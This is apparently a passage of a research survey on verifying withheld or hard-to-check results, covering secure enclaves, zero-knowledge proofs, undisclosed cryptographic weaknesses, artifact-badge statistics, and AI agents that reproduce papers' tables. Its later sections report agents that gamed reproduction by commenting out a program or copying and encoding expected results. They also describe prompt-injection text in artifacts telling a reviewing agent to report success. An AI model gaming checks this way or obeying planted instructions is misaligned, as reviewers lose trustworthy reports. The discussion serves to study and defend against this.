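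Remote access works better for artifacts that need special hardware than for secret ones. An evaluator can still copy whatever appears on the screen, and the authors can change the machine between visits and see when someone logs in.

Gated repositories are useful for model weights, such as those of a model the researchers trained to produce attacks. On Hugging Face, applicants share their username and email address with the owner, who can approve each request manually. Requesting access would expose reviewers' identities, so during double-blind review the weights should be in the anonymised archive instead. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the owner can't take them back.

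### Running a test that neither side can see

If the researchers won't show their attack inputs to M's developer, and the developer won't give anyone M's weights, the two sides could still run the test together in a secure enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

Each chip contains secret values from the factory, from which it derives a signing key. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software and signs the result. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders compare the running software with the version they inspected. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that would work like this for M:

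1. One side rents the machine, and both check its attestation.
2. The developer uploads M's weights and the code that runs it. The researchers upload the attack inputs and their scoring code. All of this travels encrypted.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide some lines, but the hidden lines can use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
4. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as "40 of 100".
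5. They shut the enclave down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Enclave technology has developed quickly. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called enclaves the most promising way to keep inputs private, but it was still unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that used only public material. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) then ran a model with 8 billion parameters in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary model.

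| Trial | Model | Test material | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined and partners, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Under two hours once everything was in place |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor |
| Trask and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | Unused prompts from MLCommons' private AILuminate benchmark, and a private set from Singapore | Less than 5% extra computation, according to Nvidia |

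Running the model in the enclave in the 2025 trial cost about 48 times as much as running it on the graphics processor. An ordinary processor without an enclave cost 21.7 times as much, which is the figure in the paper's introduction, and the enclave roughly doubled that. If each of M's 100 replies had 318 tokens, like the one in the call record shown earlier, the 31,800 tokens would cost only about $1.84 at the enclave's rate. They would take nearly five hours at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with under three minutes on the graphics processor.

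Compressing the model to fit into the enclave also changed it. The 4-bit version answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9% for the version on the graphics processor. Evertz and colleagues found that compression can greatly change how often attacks succeed, so a result from such an enclave applies only to the compressed model.

The 2026 trial avoided the slow hardware by using an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own enclave. Trask and colleagues took the 5% overhead figure from Nvidia rather than measuring it. They found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, which makes the method impractical for a conference reviewer with only a few hours. It suits a company and an auditor who expect to work together repeatedly. Models too large for one processor will need clusters of enclaves, which the researchers plan to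 try next.

The trial also required more trust in Google than the design ideally would. An enclave protects its users as long as the chip maker and the cloud company don't work together against them. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary and could not be inspected, and the team judged that replacing it would take too much work. AVERI, the non-profit institute that ran the AILuminate test, knew this and accepted it. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can agree to such a test, but weaker evidence that Google could not have obtained the prompts if it had tried.

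Readers who took no part in a test also need to be able to check it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and posts the statement to a public log. This would show that the result came from that code, but not that the code scored the replies properly.

### Proving a result without showing the evidence

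A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Researchers can use one to show that a public program produced a certain output from their secret file.

Google did this in March 2026 in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al.), which estimates what a quantum computer would need to break a widely used kind of cryptography. The researchers withheld their circuits, the step-by-step designs that a quantum computer would run, but proved that they had a circuit of a stated size that correctly performs a central part of the calculation on most inputs. Their program tried the secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all the tests only about 0.01% of the time.

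Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a false proof that Google's software accepted. The proof described a circuit that apparently needed none of the most demanding operations, while Google's circuits needed at least 2.1 million of them. The cryptography had worked as intended, but mistakes in Google's checking program made the program miscount them. Google has fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand.

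For the claim about M, the authors could use the same method on a smaller scale by committing to all 100 transcripts and proving that a public scoring script returns 40 when applied to them. This would be much easier than proving that M computed the replies, which Schnabl and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude slower than using an enclave. The proof would stop the authors from misreporting the total, but the replies might still be invented. It also would not catch a mistake in the script, just as Google's proof did not catch one in its program. Authors who choose this route should therefore publish the script early and invite people to attack it.

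### The weaknesses that two companies won't describe

The public had to rely on third parties for a much more consequential result in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but did not say what they were. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and left questions about the discoverers to the NSA.

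In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US government had referred to these findings in its announcement. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

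The British confirmation is valuable because it came from an agency with its own experts and no stake in either company's reputation. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it is unclear from Whitehouse's reported remarks whether British experts tested it themselves. Whitehouse also spoke of one discovery, while the companies describe separate findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the confirmation covers both.

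The companies' own behaviour is further evidence. They are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and they would be unlikely to take on that expense just to support an empty claim.

As an omission record, the statement gives a clear reason and strong substitute evidence, but no date or condition for release. It also lacks a cryptographic commitment, such as a published hash of the methods. If the companies publish their methods in 2028, readers won't be able to check that they had the same methods in December 2026. Anthropic published such hashes for software flaws in April, and a hash that included a secret random value would have revealed nothing about the methods.

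Just over four months earlier, the company had been much more open. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the HAWK attack was easier to check. Anyone could run its code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it produced valid signatures. The AES result was a subtle gain in speed. A machine-checked proof can help verify such a result, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem matches the intended claim.

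A demonstration could also serve as substitute evidence. If one of the December weaknesses lets someone forge signatures, the companies could ask a sceptic to choose a message, then send it back with a forged signature. This would convince the sceptic without revealing the method. However, it would reveal which algorithm is weak, which the companies are also keeping secret. If the claim is instead a gain in speed, there may be no such quick demonstration.

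### Does withholding do more good than harm?

Supporters of withholding point out that a published attack cannot be taken back. Babbush and colleagues trace the dispute to an older one in computer security, over whether to disclose all flaws or none. Most of the field settled on telling the developer first and the public after a fix. Babbush and colleagues argue that keeping the means of attack secret is consistent with this compromise when a flaw is hard to fix. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that a zero-knowledge proof lets others verify the claim while the attack stays secret.

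It is hard to show that withholding a component has prevented an attack, but there is some evidence of how long the protection lasts. Other researchers reproduced Google's secret circuits and improved on them within about two months, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). That may be enough time to repair an office assistant, but it is far too short to replace the cryptography on the internet. Google's announcement may have helped the other researchers by revealing how small a circuit could be.

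Critics reply that withholding material as dangerous can hide a weak result, even when the authors are honest. Nguyen and colleagues could expose the errors of keyword matching because they could read the replies. If another team had withheld such replies as too dangerous, its inflated success rate might have gone uncorrected. Outsiders may also be unable to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. Trail of Bits writes that, without the details of Google's circuit, it can't conclude whether Google was justified in withholding them.

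The critics also argue that defenders need real attacks to test their fixes. Brito and Baquero's results support this. One of their filters rejected the tampered data in all 65 cases for each of two simple attacks, but in none of the 65 cases for an attack they designed to evade it. A company with only the simple attacks would have missed this weakness.

The danger comes from releasing an attack to everyone, but reviewers and people who build defences get most of the benefit. Restricted access can therefore satisfy much of the case both for and against release, provided that someone other than the authors decides who gets access.

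Some defenders need to see an attack more urgently than others. Defenders can respond to the December weaknesses without seeing them, because replacement standards already exist and the companies say these don't share the same flaws. Developers of language model agents have no such standard, and they can test a fix only by attacking it. Researchers in this field therefore have a stronger duty to share their attacks with defenders than the two companies do.

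## Does artifact review work, and can AI agents do it?

Artifacts that a committee has checked run more often than unchecked ones. Many still fail when someone else runs them later, and some produce results that contradict the papers they accompany. AI agents can already reproduce published tables for less than a dollar each, but they sometimes copy the expected numbers, so a person has to check how an agent got its result.

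### What the badge counts show

The USENIX Security badge tally quoted earlier comes from *ReproDB*, a project that collects evaluation results from the websites of security and systems conferences. The table shows the counts from *USENIX Security* and percentages calculated from them.

| Year | Artifacts listed | *Functional* | *Reproduced* | *Reproduced*, share of listed | *Reproduced*, share of *Functional* |
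|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 98 | 65 | 57% | 66% |
| 2023 | 140 | 119 | 96 | 69% | 81% |
| 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 | 70% | 79% |
| 2025 | 394 | 204 | 150 | 38% | 74% |
| 2026, first cycle | 149 | 51 | 44 | 30% | 86% |

The fall from 70% in 2024 to 38% in 2025 comes from a change in who is on the list, not a collapse in quality. In 2024 authors volunteered for evaluation, and most of them wanted every badge. In 2025 USENIX made the availability check compulsory, so the list also includes authors who did the minimum. The number of artifacts with the *Reproduced* badge rose by half.

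Neither percentage is a success rate, because the tally leaves out authors who applied for the badge and failed. The last column comes closer, because authors with a *Functional* badge at least opted into the longer review, but some of them may not have applied for a higher badge.

The 2026 row covers only part of the year. It dates from April, after USENIX had announced the first cycle's badges on 11 March but before the committee's decisions for the second cycle, which were due on 29 July.

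### Do authors share more when they have to?

Two projects that measure availability seem to disagree about the effect of policy. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* calls open science mandates the most effective way to raise participation, and credits them with more than doubling it in a single year. For *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds artifact links in PDFs and ran it on close to 9,000 papers published at the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily over the whole period, with large differences between subfields. Recent policy changes coincided with a clear move to stable hosting, but not consistently with an increase in sharing.

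Both can be right, because they count different things. An author who would have put code on GitHub and skipped the evaluation in 2024 has to deposit it on Zenodo and have it checked in 2025. That adds one to ReproDB's count but doesn't change the number of papers with a link. The jump from 142 to 394 therefore probably overstates how much more material authors released, though the mandate clearly made the released material more permanent.

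Most links to recent artifacts work. When Rani and Rossow collected artifacts from 2023 to 2025 for their security scan, only 24 of 1,916 attempts to fetch one failed. But 504 of the 1,892 artifacts they obtained contained no source code.

For papers on language models, it is more useful to ask which parts of the experiment are supplied. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that chain several steps together, such as agents with tools. Two people checked each paper for eight items, similar to the seven parts of the claim about M. Controls on randomness, such as seeds and the number of runs, were missing in 75% of papers, and records of intermediate steps were missing in 61%. Among the papers on agents, 42% fully described the judge model's configuration and 31% gave the evaluation prompts. The gaps resemble the missing model details that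 Evertz and colleagues found in security and software engineering, although these weren't security papers.

Pattnayak and Bhatia also tried to reconstruct the evaluation setup of 20 of the papers from the text and appendices alone, and report success with two. That count may be too high. They required full details of the model, prompts and decoding settings, but their own table shows that none of the 20 papers fully specified any of these, so by that standard the count should be zero. The exercise also ignored code repositories, where authors often put such details, so it provides little evidence of what a reviewer with the artifact could do.

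### Does the code run?

The largest study of whether security artifacts run is dated, since it covers papers from 2013 to 2022. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years on 744 machine learning papers from the four leading security conferences. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2025), which used the data to test an AI reviewer, gives the main results. Only 298 papers had artifacts, and about 57% of these included instructions for setting up and running the code. Olszewski's team got 46% of the artifacts to run, and only 20% of the repositories they tested gave the same results as the paper.

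Olszewski and colleagues reported that committees did not significantly change the availability of artifacts, but that artifacts which had passed through evaluation worked more often than the rest. Two papers from 2026 cite this study for opposite conclusions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) cites it as evidence that committees did not significantly improve the availability or functionality of artifacts, which is right about availability but wrong about functionality. Rani and Rossow cite it as evidence that evaluation improves success rates.

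The better record of evaluated artifacts doesn't settle whether review works either, because evaluation was voluntary and authors whose code already worked had the most reason to sign up. The committee probably caused some of the difference, since evaluators report faults and authors fix them, but nobody has separated this effect from self-selection. The data are also limited, because only one of the four conferences had a committee in that period.

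### Can anyone use it later?

Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested 97 artifacts that had already passed the hardest check. The artifacts came from the PETS and ACSAC conferences, some from 2020 and some from a recent year. According to Ballon's *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, the researchers tried to find, install and run each artifact from its published instructions, without contacting its authors. When something broke, they looked for a fix with web searches and AI tools, and they generally stopped after an hour.

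Twelve of the 97 artifacts had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Another 23 needed hardware or software that the researchers didn't expect a typical user to have. That left 62 to try, of which 43 ran within the hour. Only 23 were easy, meaning they took less than ten minutes of active work.

The 44% figure counts all 97 artifacts. Among the 62 that the researchers could try, the share is 69%. The badges may still have been deserved, because an evaluator often has weeks and can ask the authors for help. But three artifacts had stopped working only four months after their evaluation, so a badge can go out of date before many people have read the paper.

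Although the study is about reuse, it mostly tested whether the artifacts' programs would start. Adapting a program to new data is harder, so the share of artifacts that another team could build on may be even lower. The study didn't test whether the papers' claims were true.

A package of stored replies and a short scoring script should keep working longer than most of these artifacts because it depends on little other software, but none of the studies has measured this.

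### Living artifacts

Mirkovic and Balenson propose to deal with this decay by letting artifacts change. The published version would stay in its archive. Other researchers could update the code for new systems, extend it and publish their own versions, each linked to and from the original. Everything would run on shared public infrastructure, and later contributors would get credit for their work.

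The main objection is that someone has to do all this upkeep, even after students graduate and grants end. If an artifact can break in four months, maintenance has to start almost immediately and continue indefinitely. Open-source software survives this way when enough people depend on it, but few research artifacts have that many users. ReproDB lists 377 GitHub repositories from USENIX Security, and five of them hold 31% of all the stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Stars are a poor measure of willingness to fix someone else's code, but they suggest that most artifacts would wait a long time for a volunteer.

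The proposal makes most sense for the few artifacts that other teams need repeatedly, such as a test environment for agents or a widely used judge. Shared infrastructure would reduce the effort these require, and the people who benefit could do the work.

Upkeep also can't bring back a closed model. If the company behind M retires it, a volunteer can run the attack code on M's successor, but the new success rate supports a claim about the successor, not the original claim about M.

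### A first attempt at an automated reviewer

Heye and colleagues built a three-stage toolkit for security conferences. They report that it classifies over 72% of papers correctly and sets up nearly 30% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. Both figures are accurate, but they make the toolkit sound more useful than it was.

The rating stage uses only the paper and the artifact's instructions. The researchers gave each of 12 papers to Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, once with a prompt about work that is easy to reproduce and once with a prompt about work that is hard to reproduce. The researchers then compared the model's internal states and extracted the main direction in which they differed. A new paper's position along that direction is its score, and papers below a cut-off can be dropped before anyone spends time on their code.

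With the chosen cut-off, the stage kept 53 of the 56 papers whose code ran, which is the recall of almost 95% that the researchers stress. Their percentages imply that it also kept 71 of the 74 papers whose code didn't run. Three of the six papers it dropped had working code, so it was correct only as often as a filter that kept every paper would have been.

In the preparation stage, an agent based on GPT-4o mini tries to install and run the artifact. It issues a command, reads the output and tries again if something fails. It set up 23 of the 82 artifacts (28%) that Olszewski and colleagues had run from the authors' instructions alone. It also reported success with 46 others. Some of these successes may be real, since an agent can install a dependency missing from the instructions, but others may be false, and the published figures don't separate them. When the agent fails, it leaves a log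 of what it tried, which could save a human evaluator some time.

Together, the two stages judged 91 of 126 papers correctly (72%). However, the code for 93 of these papers didn't run, so always answering "doesn't run" would have scored 74%.

The last stage looks for common flaws in the design of machine learning studies, such as testing only in the laboratory. It detected seven kinds of flaw with at least 90% accuracy and did no better than chance on an eighth. The researchers had only 30 labelled papers and used ten to set up the method, leaving 20 for testing, so one misjudged paper could change the accuracy by five percentage points.

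### Reproducing a table without seeing it

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent with a narrower task. Given a paper, its artifact and one table of results, Artisan has to write a script that produces the table. Anyone can then read the script and rerun it without the agent.

Artisan works in a loop:

1. It receives the table with the digits of the results replaced by question marks.
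2. It explores the artifact, runs code and submits a script.
3. A program runs the script in a fresh container and compares the output with the real table. If some values are wrong, the agent learns which ones were right, but not what the others should be.
4. If all values match, a second language model reads the script and judges whether it computed the results or merely copied them. Copied results go back to the agent.

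The researchers count two kinds of reproduction as successful. A full reproduction runs the experiment from the start. A "last-mile" reproduction processes raw data stored in the artifact, which is the same as recomputing a result from frozen evidence.

With GPT-5.1, Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables, 24 fully and 20 from stored data. On average, each table cost $0.45 and took 48 minutes. A simple coding agent without the hidden digits or the two checks reproduced 14.

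The tables came from papers chosen for feasibility. Baek and Pradel began with 114 software engineering papers whose artifacts had earned a reusability badge. They removed papers that didn't use Docker, a common container program, and those that needed special hardware, long running times or restricted services, including seven that used OpenAI's models. They kept only results that come out the same every time. Rerunning the attack on M would fail nearly all of these criteria, but recounting the 40 successes in its stored replies would meet them.

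Even in this favourable sample, many badged artifacts did not fully reproduce their papers' results. Baek first tried 32 of the artifacts by hand, and in nine cases could not reproduce a single table within eight hours, usually because data or scripts were missing. Of the remaining 23 papers, 13 had tables that disagreed with the artifact, 20 tables in total. Nine of these tables disagreed because the public files differed from those used for the paper, five because of copying errors, four because of rounding errors, and two because of faults in the code or data. The researchers reported the 16 discrepancies that were more than rounding errors, and the papers' authors confirmed 14.

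The committees had not necessarily been careless, because the reusable badge doesn't require anyone to check that the code produced the numbers in the paper. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* points out that the badge only certifies that the code can produce results. An agent that costs 45 cents per table could check the numbers before the paper appears. A person still had to decide whether each mismatch was a real error and who had made it.

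### From running code to awarding badges

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, wanted an agent to recommend badges. They found that ACM's definitions explain what each badge means but not how to verify it, so they first wrote a detailed rubric based on existing policies and interviews with 20 people who had experience with artifacts. When two of the researchers tried a draft of the rubric on 24 artifacts, they agreed on the final badge for only 54% of them. They disagreed, for example, about whether a *Functional* artifact has to reproduce everything or only run a representative part.

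The finished agent, ArtifactCopilot, works through the rubric in a fixed order and must save evidence at each step before continuing. It ran on DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which the researchers chose for its low cost. On 60 artifacts from recent software engineering conferences, it recommended the same badge as the human reviewers 71% of the time, at about 13 cents per run. When it judged an artifact to be functional, it was almost always right, but it missed about ten of the 34 that deserved the badge.

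The rubric affected agreement with human reviewers more than the choice of agent did. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the same model, agreed with the reviewers in 39% of cases when it had only ACM's policy. With the new rubric and step-by-step instructions, it agreed in 68%, almost as often as ArtifactCopilot. Clearer rules might help human reviewers just as much.

Wu's team assigned the reference badges themselves, using the same rubric as the agent, so the 71% partly measures whether both followed the same rules. The agent was also inconsistent, giving the same badge in all three runs for only 32 of the 60 artifacts. If a conference ran it only once, some authors' badges would depend on luck.

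In a small trial, eight researchers reviewed artifacts with and without ArtifactCopilot's reports. With a report, they were somewhat more confident (4.06 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale) and reached the same decision as the agent in 15 of 16 reviews. This may be because the reports were good or because the reviewers went along with them. The trial can't settle which, because the paper doesn't report how often the decisions were correct.

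### Do newer models do better?

Stronger models help a great deal, as Baek and Pradel's comparison shows. Each number in the table is out of 60 tasks.

| Model | Artisan: reproduced | Artisan: copied | Simple agent: reproduced | Simple agent: copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 24 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 2 | 14 | 12 |

The strongest of the three models reproduced the most tables with either agent. It also copied the most in the simple agent, where nobody checked its method. A more capable model is better at finding the answer by any route, including copying.

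All three teams used models well behind the best available at the end of 2026. Heye and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, so their 28% is weak evidence of what an agent could do today. The other two results probably understate it as well. The studies can't be ranked because Heye and colleagues used old security artifacts that often didn't run for people either, while Baek and Pradel kept only tables that a person had already reproduced.

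Better models may not remove the hardest part of artifact review. Most of ArtifactCopilot's remaining disagreements with people arose after the code was running, and were about whether an output supports a claim or whether a demonstration shows that an artifact is reusable.

### How an automated reviewer can go wrong

Running an artifact means running a stranger's code. An agent does this faster and with less caution than a human reviewer, and it often needs internet access to download other software. Heye and colleagues ran each artifact in its own container and deleted the container afterwards. This protects the next review and most of the host computer, although they warn that access to graphics processors may add risks. Code in a container with internet access can also leak anything stored there, so passwords and paid access keys should be kept outside.

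An artifact can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, such as a code comment telling it to report success. Heye and colleagues consider the danger negligible because the code runs in a sandbox, experts look at the results, and cheating authors would face penalties. That may be true for most computer science, but papers on attacks against language models are an exception. The package for the claim about M contains 100 inputs written to make an assistant disobey its user. An agent that opens the file to check the count is reading text designed to hijack software like itself, even though the authors are honest. None of the three teams reports planting such text to test its agent. Until someone does, agents should handle these files through scripts that count and score the replies, without reading the attack text.

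Agents can also make a reproduction look successful when it isn't. During development, Heye and colleagues' agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors, which left it computing nothing. They responded by changing the agent's instructions. Baek and Pradel found agents that copied expected results into their scripts, including one that encoded the expected table so that it wouldn't appear openly. In a sample of 30 scripts with copied results, 12 took them from result files in the artifact, seven from the paper's PDF, seven from saved notebook outputs, three from clues in the paper's text and one from a preprint the agent had downloaded.

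Hiding the digits is clearly not enough to prevent copying. When the researchers switched off the second check, a model that judges a script's method, the number of copied results rose from 2 to 21 of 60. The model wrongly accepted 3 of 30 copied results and rejected 2 of 60 genuine reproductions, one of them because it can't run a script to see where a file comes from.

Repairs are harder to judge than copies. In one case, Artisan got the wrong values for a table of statistics, and the checking program rejected them. The agent then found that the paper reports values corrected for multiple tests, while the artifact's code saved them before the correction. It added the missing step, and the numbers matched. The repair was sensible because the paper describes the correction. But the agent's method is to change the analysis until the expected number appears, which could also produce a match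 that the paper doesn't justify. A reader told only that the table "reproduced" also wouldn't know that the published code doesn't produce it.

Wu and colleagues deal with this by making the agent log every intervention on a scale from zero to four. Installing a missing program scores one. Changing the algorithm, the measure or the way results are produced scores four, and an artifact that needs such a change can't get the *Functional* badge. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which the system keeps every command and intermediate file and a second agent compares them with steps written by an expert in the field.

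For the claim about M, the reproduction manifest allows a test that takes less work. After the agent has finished, a person can hash the replies and the scoring script again to see whether the agent changed them. The claim's row in the claim-to-artifact index gives the expected value, 40 successes, which helps a human checker, but an agent could simply print that number. Conferences that use agents should remove the expected values from the agent's copy of the index and make the comparison themselves.

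Confidentiality is a separate obstacle. An agent that runs on a commercial model sends unpublished work to an outside company, and ACM CCS forbids its reviewers to do that. Heye and colleagues recommend developing local models for this purpose. The small local model they tried as an agent often produced invalid commands, but far better open models have appeared since.

### Has anyone tested the index itself?

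None of these studies appears to have compared the same packages with and without a claim-to-artifact index, so the case for the index still depends on argument and indirect evidence.

Some of that evidence is encouraging. Wu and colleagues observed that their agent gave steadier verdicts on artifacts with explicit links between outputs and claims, and they recommend such links to authors. Baek and Pradel examined six tables that three different agents all reproduced. For five of them, the artifact's instructions gave clear steps for reproducing the results. One of the five had the exact command for the table, which is the core of an index row. But careful authors tend to write both good instructions and good code, so neither observation shows that the links caused the better results.

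Testing directly whether an index helps an agent review an artifact would now be cheap. Researchers could write indexes for 60 artifacts and have an agent review each artifact three times with its index and three times without. At ArtifactCopilot's price, the 360 runs would cost about $45. Writing the indexes would take far longer than running the agent, and the result would apply only to agents. To learn whether an index helps people, researchers would have to recruit reviewers and time them.
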